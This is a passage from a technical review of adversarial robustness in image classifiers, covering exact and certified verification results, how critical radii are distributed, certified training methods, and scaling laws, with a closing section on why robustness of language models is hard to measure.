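| Fully connected, 512 units | PGD | 80.2% | 0.268 to 0.271 | 35% |
| Fully connected, about 3,000 units | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.073 to 0.076 | 19% |
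| Fully connected, about 3,000 units | One-step adversarial | 97.8% | 0.223 to 0.226 | 36% |
| Fully connected, about 3,000 units | PGD | 78.2% | 0.290 to 0.293 | 31% |
| Convolutional, about 8,000 units | Ordinary | 98.6% | 0.127 to 0.143 | 78% |
| Convolutional, about 8,000 units | PGD, radius 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.133 to 0.186 | 99% |
| Convolutional, about 8,000 units | PGD, radius 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.288 to 0.324 | 100% |

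On the larger fully connected network, PGD training raised the average critical radius almost fourfold, close to the factor of 4.2 from 2017. Part of the increase could come from averaging over different images, since the PGD-trained network classified 77 of the 100 test images correctly and the ordinary one 93. But the increase is still more than threefold if every misclassified image is given a critical radius of zero.

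The convolutional network adversarially trained at a radius of 0.3 also clearly improved. For the one trained at 0.1, the range overlaps with that of the ordinary network, so the proofs do not show whether training helped. Attacks suggest that it did, since PGD at a test radius of 0.2 left the ordinary network with 10.8% accuracy and the one trained at 0.1 with 40.6%.

Comparing only the lower limits would favour networks that are easy to verify. Bosman, Berger and colleagues also measured a smaller convolutional network trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training. Its average critical radius was between 0.149 and 0.155, compared with 0.159 to 0.196 for a PGD-trained version. The lower limits differ by 0.010 and the upper limits by 0.041.

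Adversarial training made verification harder in most of these experiments, the opposite of its effect in 2017. On the network with 512 units, timeouts rose from 3 to 209 with one-step training and to 178 with PGD.

The results for a traffic-sign classifier with about 1,000 units also support the finding. Its average critical radius was at most 0.013 after ordinary training and at least 0.027 after PGD training, although PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 61.3%. For a larger fully connected network classifying the same signs, the ranges for the two training methods overlap.

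The proofs give much less information about CIFAR-10. In the next table, an image is settled if the verifier narrowed its critical radius to one brightness step, and partly settled if the verifier returned an answer at some radii but failed at others needed to settle the image. The table's shares also cover only correctly classified images.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy (PGD, 8/255) | Settled | Partly settled | No answer at any radius |
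|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 54.0% | 1.6% | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| Fully connected | One-step adversarial | 36.7% | 25.6% | 17% | 31% | 51% |
| Fully connected | PGD | 51.0% | 26.4% | 9% | 30% | 62% |
| Large convolutional | Ordinary | 65.0% | 0.4% | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Large convolutional | One-step adversarial | 58.8% | 33.1% | 2% | 44% | 54% |
| Large convolutional | PGD | 59.3% | 35.7% | 2% | 51% | 47% |
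| Small residual | Ordinary | 74.5% | 0.0% | 69% | 12% | 19% |
| Small residual | One-step adversarial | 43.9% | 29.3% | 37% | 3% | 60% |

Most of the failed CIFAR-10 tests ended in errors such as running out of memory, not in timeouts. The graphics cards had only 11 gigabytes of memory, so the verifier could probably settle more images on newer hardware. Bosman, Berger and colleagues considered the CIFAR-10 results too incomplete to analyse further. They also chose not to add images selected for being verifiable, since this would have biased the sample towards easy ones.

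Even so, adversarial training can hardly have made these networks less robust at 8/255, because the ordinary versions kept at most 1.6% accuracy under attack. If it had brought no benefit, PGD would have had to miss an adversarial example on nearly every image that it failed to break, which is between a quarter and a third of the test set. *SoundnessBench* shows that a network can have adversarial examples that attacks miss, but nothing suggests that ordinary adversarial training produces them on this scale. Adversarial training therefore very probably raised true robust accuracy on all three architectures. The size of the increase is unknown and could be well below the 24 to 35 points that the attack results suggest.

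Some forms of adversarial training fail. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained with the simplest one-step attack at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 84.89% and an accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack. The 0.00% is exact even without a proof, because true robust accuracy cannot be lower. The network had learned to resist only the one-step attack. At 2/255, the same method gave 74.72% under AutoAttack. The evidence therefore supports extending the 2017 finding to adversarial training that uses a strong enough attack, but not to all adversarial training.

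### Are critical radii distributed in the same way?

Bosman, Berger and colleagues also studied how the critical radius varies from image to image. They used 12 ordinarily trained, fully connected MNIST networks that researchers often use to test verifiers, after dropping three others because of memory problems and incompatible inputs. For each network, they measured the critical radius of the correctly classified images among the first 100 training and first 100 test images. The measurements took over 8,000 hours of processor time. Failed tests widened the gap for only 61 of the 2,301 combinations of network and image, so timeouts can have caused very little selection here.

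For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Under this distribution, most images have a fairly small critical radius and a few have a much larger one. If this held generally, a researcher could measure a hundred images and estimate robust accuracy at any radius.

The test's failure to reject a log-normal distribution is weak evidence for one, because it used only a hundred images. When the researchers measured 400 images on five of the networks, the test no longer supported a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded values. The distribution may also be only approximately log-normal, with the difference showing up in a larger sample. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that on MNIST classifiers, the distributions for different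 classes differ significantly in most cases, which also makes a single simple shape less likely.

The log-normal shape did not carry over to other kinds of training. For the two fully connected MNIST architectures that the researchers retrained adversarially, the statistical test rejected a log-normal distribution on the test images every time. The pattern was nearly reversed for the traffic-sign networks, where neither of the two ordinary fully connected networks had a log-normal distribution but most of the adversarially trained versions were consistent with one. However, many of the traffic-sign searches included failed tests, so the measured shapes may partly reflect where the verifier stopped.

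The researchers found no significant difference in critical radii between training and test images on any network they analysed, whatever the training method, which suggests that critical radii generalise to new images. But with about 100 images in each group, the statistical test can usually detect a difference only if the two distributions are about 19 percentage points apart at some radius. The average critical radius was lower on the test images for ten of the 12 ordinary networks and equal for the other two. This could indicate a small loss of robustness on new images, or the 100 test images could be slightly harder, since all 12 networks used the same ones.

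The ranking of images by critical radius also varied between networks. The rank correlation between two ordinary networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. An image that is easy to attack on one network is therefore only somewhat more likely to be easy to attack on another, and images that are robust on one verified network may not be robust in general.

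Rankings of networks depended on the radius too. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At 0.04, the figures were 49% for the first and 66% for the second. A finding that one network is more robust than another may therefore not hold at a different radius, even for the same networks and images.

Robustness may generalise to new images equally well under all kinds of training. No evidence so far contradicts this, but it hasn't been established. The log-normal shape was found in small, ordinarily trained, fully connected MNIST networks, and there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

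### Do robustness proofs rely on the same features?

In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) asked which parts of an image a robustness proof depends on. They compared convolutional networks trained ordinarily, with PGD, with CROWN-IBP certified training, and with COLT, which they describe as combining adversarial and certified training.

Their method looks at the last hidden layer, where the verifier has computed a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each unit. It first estimates how much each unit matters to the proof:

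importance = |w| × the larger of |l| and |u|

Here w is the unit's weight towards the correct class minus its weight towards the wrong one. A unit with w = 0.5 and limits of 0 and 3 has an importance of 1.5, so removing it can change the lower limit on the margin by at most 1.5. If that limit is 2, the proof still works without the unit. The method removes the less important units in large groups and reruns the verifier after each removal, until it has a small set that is enough for the proof. To see which pixels affect a remaining unit, the researchers average its gradient over 100 random images within the permitted radius.

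They ran the method on 500 test images per network, using DeepZ, a fast incomplete verifier.

| Data and radius | Training | Images proved robust (of 500) | Units in the last hidden layer | Units left in the proof (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | Ordinary | 297 | 256 | 2 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | PGD | 410 | 1,000 | 3 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | COLT | 447 | 250 | 6 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | CROWN-IBP | 482 | 128 | 4 |
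| CIFAR-10, 0.2/255 | Ordinary | 255 | 100 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2/255 | PGD | 235 | 100 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2/255 | COLT | 265 | 250 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 265 | 256 | 3 |

A few units were enough for most proofs under every kind of training, but which pixels those units responded to depended on the training. In ordinarily trained networks, the most important unit responded partly to the object and partly to the background. PGD training removed much of the dependence on the background. CROWN-IBP removed most of it, but also some of the dependence on the object. COLT removed much of the dependence on the background and kept the dependence on the parts of the object that a person would find relevant. Training with a larger radius also made the most important unit respond to fewer pixels.

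These results limit what anyone can infer from certified networks about the features that other networks use. A researcher who had studied only the CROWN-IBP networks, where proofs are easiest, would have concluded that robustness proofs hardly use the background, which is wrong for the ordinary networks.

The training method may not explain all of the differences. The networks came from several public collections and had different architectures, and the researchers judged the pixel maps by eye on representative images. The proofs also cover only the images that DeepZ could prove robust. Those were 297 of the 500 MNIST images for the ordinary network and 482 for the CROWN-IBP network, so the two networks were compared partly on different images.

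The radius was also very small, because DeepZ could not prove much about the ordinary networks at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 it was a fifth of one brightness step, so the permitted region contains no image file other than the original. For the robustly trained networks, the researchers repeated the analysis at 2/255 and found similar features. This experiment does not show whether the same is true of ordinary networks.

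Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether the features depend on the verifier. When they used plain interval bounds instead of DeepZ, the most important unit was the same in at least 97.87% of cases. This check covered only images that both methods could prove robust, and it left out the ordinary networks because interval bounds could prove so little about them. The features in a proof may therefore still depend on the verifier for ordinary networks, even if they don't for robustly trained ones.

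## Do they hold for larger networks and harder data?

A classifier for large photographs has more parameters, input values and classes than a small verified network, and it usually learns from more images. Any of these differences could change a finding about robustness, and they usually grow together.

| Data | Input values | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 60,000 |
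| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet, at the usual size | 150,528 | 1,000 | about 1.3 million |

### More parameters

One reason to expect larger networks to be more robust is that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one. It has to separate by class the whole box of permitted perturbations around each image, not just the image itself. Madry and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. They started with a network of two filters in the first layer, four in the second and then 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. With adversarial training, networks fitted the adversarial examples better as their size increased. The smallest ones gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

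A researcher who had tried adversarial training only on networks that small might have concluded that it doesn't work. But size alone does not determine whether it works, because the network that Carlini and colleagues verified had only 72 hidden units and still became more robust.

Without adversarial training, extra parameters seem to help much less. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that widening a seven-layer network brought no real robustness once the tests included the Carlini-Wagner attack. The effect of size is even less clear across different designs. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared networks that label every pixel of an image. Attacks affected a 1.5-megabyte network about as much as a 512.6-megabyte one, and neither the largest nor the most accurate network was the most robust.

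Much larger experiments with adversarial training came later. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of residual network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The networks had between 6 and 316 million parameters and saw between 5 and 100 million images, which came from image generators because CIFAR-10 itself is so small. The researchers then fitted this formula to the test results:

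loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger network means fewer training images. With good synthetic images, the formula's optimal N is proportional to the budget to the power 0.48, and its optimal D to the budget to the power 0.52. A budget ten times larger should therefore go to a network about 3.0 times larger and about 3.3 times as many images.

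The researchers used these recommendations to train new networks. The first row below is the earlier record-holder of the same architecture family.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record, 70 layers | 267 million | 70.69% |
| 82 layers, same training budget | 79 million | 71.59% |
| 94 layers, 500 million training images | – | 73.71% |

The middle row shows that a smaller network can be more robust than a larger one if it is trained on more data. According to the formula, a network half the best size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss. That is mildly good news for verification, but 79 million parameters is still a lot. The adversarially trained CNN7 has only a little over ten million, and complete verification produced no proofs for it on the few images tested.

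The large network's robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack was a record in 2024. The interval-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 competition have a true robust accuracy of at most 36.83% at the same radius. For the two to be equal, AutoAttack would have to overstate the large network's robustness by about 37 points. So exact measurements at this radius very likely come from networks roughly half as robust as the best ones.

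### Can scale alone finish the job?

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, several hundred million times as many as their best network needed. The exact figures from such a long extrapolation deserve little confidence. The researchers fitted the results in three ways and got similar recommendations from each, which supports the trend within the range they tested but cannot show that it continues beyond that range.

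They also looked into why accuracy might level off below 100%. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to classify the same altered images. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly showed its original class. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different animal or object.

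If people could classify all the altered images that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. This is strikingly close to the predicted plateau, but the match could be partly a coincidence. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how people would perform against an attack designed for them. The study also needs repeating because it had only three raters, all from the same team.

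The invalid images also matter for exact measurement. A verifier counts any change of label as an adversarial example, even if a person would also change the label. True robust accuracy, as researchers define it, must therefore be below 100% at 8/255 for any network that labels images as people do. This limit is easy to overlook in experiments with networks that reach only 35%. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the best network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

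### Width and depth in certified training

For networks trained on interval bounds, adding layers stopped helping after seven, as noted earlier, but widening the networks kept helping up to 16 times the standard width.

The theory of Mao, Müller and colleagues explains why interval training needs width that ordinary training may not. Suppose the input data vary in only 100 directions. A layer of 100 units can then pass on all the information about individual images, and a later layer can reconstruct them perfectly. But if the directions are random and the input is very large, the smallest box around the reconstructed values is about eight times as wide as the original box, and the box from interval arithmetic is about 64 times as wide. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this widening by copying each value.

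The next table gives certified accuracy for standard and wider versions of CNN7. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights.

| Data and radius | Method | Standard width | Wider | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.10% | 98.23% (4×) | +0.13 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38% | 93.85% (4×) | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% (2×) | +0.33 |
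| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% (2×) | +0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% (2×) | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% (2×) | +0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% (2×) | +0.46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% (2×) | +0.15 |

Width increased certified accuracy in 10 of the paper's 11 comparisons and slightly reduced it in the other, although the text describes an improvement in every setting. The direction is fairly consistent, but the gains are all small and some could be chance. One of the wide competition networks of 2026 had a lower certified accuracy than its standard version, but it also had many more timeouts.

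A finding about width from certified networks may not hold for adversarially trained ones. Mao, Müller and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wu and colleagues, which observed that wider adversarially trained networks were more accurate but less stable under perturbation.

### More input values

A linear classifier shows why a larger input might make a network more vulnerable. As in the discussion of sparsity, an attacker can change its score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is called their ℓ1 norm. Now suppose that the sum of the squared weights is 1 whatever the number of input values, d, and that all the weights have the same magnitude. Each must then have magnitude 1/√d, so the ℓ1 norm is d × 1/√d = √d. For a radius of 0.1, this gives:

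| Input values | Magnitude of each weight | ℓ1 norm | Largest change in the score | Typical change from random noise of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.0357 | 28 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 0.0026 | 388 | 38.8 | 0.1 |

The largest change an attacker can make is almost 14 times greater with the larger input. Random noise has the same effect at both input sizes because most of its changes cancel out.

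Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) extended this argument to deep ReLU networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They proved that, before training, the effect of a small attack grows with √d for almost any arrangement of fully connected and convolutional layers. Their key assumption is that the initial weights are random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit. Developers usually choose weights this way so that signals neither explode nor vanish. The proof also assumes that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs independently of the weights, and it does not cover residual networks.

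Training can break these assumptions. Suppose someone enlarges an image by replacing each pixel with m identical copies. Splitting each weight equally among the m copies of its pixel leaves the score and the ℓ1 norm unchanged, so the larger input is no more vulnerable than the small one. But the sum of the squared weights becomes m times smaller, and the √d rule depends entirely on that sum staying fixed.

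To find out what training does, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images in this way from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, and trained similar networks with the same number of parameters on each size. The largest images have 64 times as many input values as the originals, so the theory predicts an eightfold increase in sensitivity. After ordinary training, sensitivity did grow in proportion to √d, while clean accuracy stayed the same.

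Adversarial training weakened the effect and, at high enough strength, removed it, although clean accuracy began to fall at about that point. Networks for all four image sizes ended up with much the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. On real photographs from ImageNet, with the classes merged into 12 groups, adversarial training gave better trade-offs with images of 256 by 256 pixels than with shrunken versions of the same images.

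The test attacks were only 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of one brightness step. A network is closer to linear over such a small region than over the usual radii, so the √d rule may fit less well at 8/255. Still, the experiments suggest that findings from small images are more likely to overstate robustness on large images for ordinarily trained networks than for adversarially trained ones. The competition's VGG16 cases have ImageNet-sized inputs but are too few and too varied to settle the question.

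### More training data

Robustness may need more data than ordinary accuracy, as *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* argues. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found evidence of this on CIFAR-10. As training continued, the networks became less sensitive to small changes in the training images but more sensitive to small changes in new ones. The gap widened with the number of input values. Bosman and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between training and test images in their exact measurements, mostly of small MNIST networks.

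Certified training can produce a large gap between training and test certified accuracy, even on MNIST. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which tightens the interval bound on the final output. At a radius of 0.1, one of the paper's networks had a certified accuracy of 99.99% on the training images and 94.37% on the test images. An ℓ1 penalty lowered the training figure to 99.02% and raised the test figure to 96.40%. These figures come from quick bounds, so part of the gap could come from looser bounds on new images.

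Data quality also affects how much a larger network helps. When Bartoldson and colleagues used their worst image generator, they found that most of a larger budget should go to a larger network, with N growing as the budget to the power 0.73 and D only to the power 0.27. With better images, the two powers were much closer. One network trained entirely on synthetic images reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, above the earlier record. A study that varies only network size can therefore reach different conclusions depending on the data it uses.

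### More classes

A network with K classes is robust on an image only if the correct class still scores higher than all K − 1 others under attack. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of reaching each wrong class, independently of the rest. The image then has a 91% chance of being robust with ten classes, 14% with 200 and 0.004% with 1,000. Real classes are far from independent, since a photograph of a cat may be close to "lynx" but nowhere near "teapot", so the true effect of adding classes must be much weaker.

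Mao, Balauca and Vechev used the same architecture for CIFAR-10 and for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With PGD training, accuracy under attack was 82% of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, but only 71% on TinyImageNet, even though the radius there was half as large. This fits the prediction, but TinyImageNet also has larger images and only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

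None of these studies varied only the number of classes. Researchers could do so by grouping the classes of an already verified network and counting confusion within a group as correct. Robust accuracy could not fall, and the size of any increase would show how much of the difficulty comes from similar classes.

The number of classes also affects how long training takes. CROWN-IBP needs a separate bound for each class, so with ten classes it can in theory take up to about ten times as long as plain IBP. Zhang and colleagues measured a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. With hundreds of classes, developers use a shortcut called loss fusion, which bounds the training loss directly. The version researchers test on ten classes may therefore differ from the one they use on 200.

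### Do rankings of training methods persist?

Even if accuracy changes with size, small networks could still show which training method is better. Zhang and colleagues ran an unusually broad test of CROWN-IBP against plain IBP, using 18 small and medium-sized architectures for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP was ahead in almost every comparison of the best, median and worst results for each group of architectures.

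The ranking held even though the results varied widely. Across ten small MNIST networks at a radius of 0.3, the share of images without a proof ranged from 8.87% to 16.83% with CROWN-IBP and from 10.54% to 20.47% with IBP. A single small network would therefore have been a good guide to which method was better, but not to the accuracy of the other networks.

The researchers also trained three networks of increasing size with each method, using three schedules for mixing the ordinary loss with the bound-based loss. The table shows CROWN-IBP's lead in certified accuracy, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

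| Weight of the ordinary loss during training | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero throughout | +2.36 | +2.98 | +4.28 |
| Falls from 100% to 50% | −0.47 | +2.03 | +3.13 |
| Falls from 100% to zero | −0.22 | +3.66 | +3.05 |

CROWN-IBP did worse on the small network in two of the three rows, although the paper describes it as consistently better. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. But the small network has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, much like the one that Tjeng, Xiao and their colleagues verified exactly. A researcher limited to that design could easily have chosen the worse method for the large network. Across all radii and schedules for these three networks, CROWN-IBP did better in 60 of 63 comparisons, worse in two, and tied in one.

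The effect of network size can also depend on the training method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, when training used no ordinary loss, certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP rose from 46.1% on the small network to 50.4% on the medium one and 54.0% on the large one. For IBP, it rose from 43.6% to 46.1% and then fell to 44.8%. The CROWN-IBP results at this radius use its own tighter bound, which may explain part of its lead.

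Later studies found more reversals after retuning the methods. These are the certified accuracies that Mao, Balauca and Vechev measured on CNN7:

| Data and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 57.11% | 63.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 32.59% | 35.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 22.14% | 20.96% |

CROWN-IBP came last at 8/255, the radius at which it had led by three or four points on Zhang and colleagues' large network, but it beat both other methods on TinyImageNet. Loss fusion may explain the result at 8/255, since the retuned version used it and Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP generally did better on CIFAR-10 without it. In their own search at 8/255, the two older methods did best among networks with relatively high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did better when lower clean accuracy was acceptable.

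Width can also change how methods rank. In the width comparison above, IBP and SABR were practically tied at 8/255 on the standard network, but SABR led by almost a point on the wide one.

Training settings do not always transfer either. For SABR, Kaulen and colleagues found that increasing the training radius more slowly improved results on CIFAR-10, while increasing it faster worked better on TinyImageNet. Developers who tune a method on small data and reuse the settings on harder data may therefore underestimate the method. A lead of several points across many architectures is reasonably likely to persist on larger networks trained in the same way, but a lead of less than a point on one architecture is very weak evidence. A change of dataset or tuning can reverse even the larger lead.

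### What can attacks on large models show?

For most large networks, the only evidence about robustness comes from attacks, which give an upper limit on robust accuracy, so trends are hard to interpret. Suppose that a small and a large network both have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and that an attack misses adversarial examples on 2% of images for the small one and 12% for the large one. Measured robust accuracy would then be 52% for the small network and 62% for the large one, although the two are equally robust.

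Comparing a small network's exact robust accuracy with a large network's accuracy under attack can prove that the large network is less robust, but not that it is more robust. If the small network has an exact robust accuracy of 60% and an attack reduces the large one to 50%, the large network is certainly less robust. If the attack leaves it at 70%, it is probably more robust, but this isn't proved. The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues has the same limitation because they fitted it to attack results. Their 40-step attack usually gives accuracies only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack, but both attacks could miss the same adversarial examples.

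Researchers can check whether a trend holds under a stronger attack. Madry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that nearly all the runs ended with similar losses. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would rarely find points with much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist. The hidden adversarial examples in *SoundnessBench* show that such points can exist, at least in networks trained to contain them.

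Language models are even further from exact measurement. Llama 7B, which is fairly small by current standards, has 6.7 billion parameters, almost 90,000 times as many as the largest vision transformer in the 2026 verification competition. Text also consists of separate tokens, which are words or parts of words, so there is no direct equivalent of changing every pixel by up to ε. An attacker may instead add any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 of them.

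Attack success is also harder to define for a chatbot than for an image classifier. A classifier fails when it returns the wrong label, but a person or another model has to judge whether a chatbot has given harmful advice. If the judge wrongly counts harmless answers as harmful, the measured robustness can be too low, and an attack no longer gives a reliable upper limit on robustness. The invalid CIFAR-10 images cause a similar problem. A trend across language models of different sizes could therefore come from changes in the models, the strength of the attack or the judge's mistakes.

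Bartoldson and colleagues worry that the lack of a strong defence for a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 may mean that making large general-purpose models robust is impractical or even impossible. They argue from failure on small data to failure on large data, whereas Carlini and colleagues argued from success to success. The worry is plausible because adversarial training already takes a great deal of compute on CIFAR-10. But the two problems differ in their inputs, permitted attacks and definition of failure, so the CIFAR-10 scaling formula cannot be used to predict how robust a language model of a given size will be.
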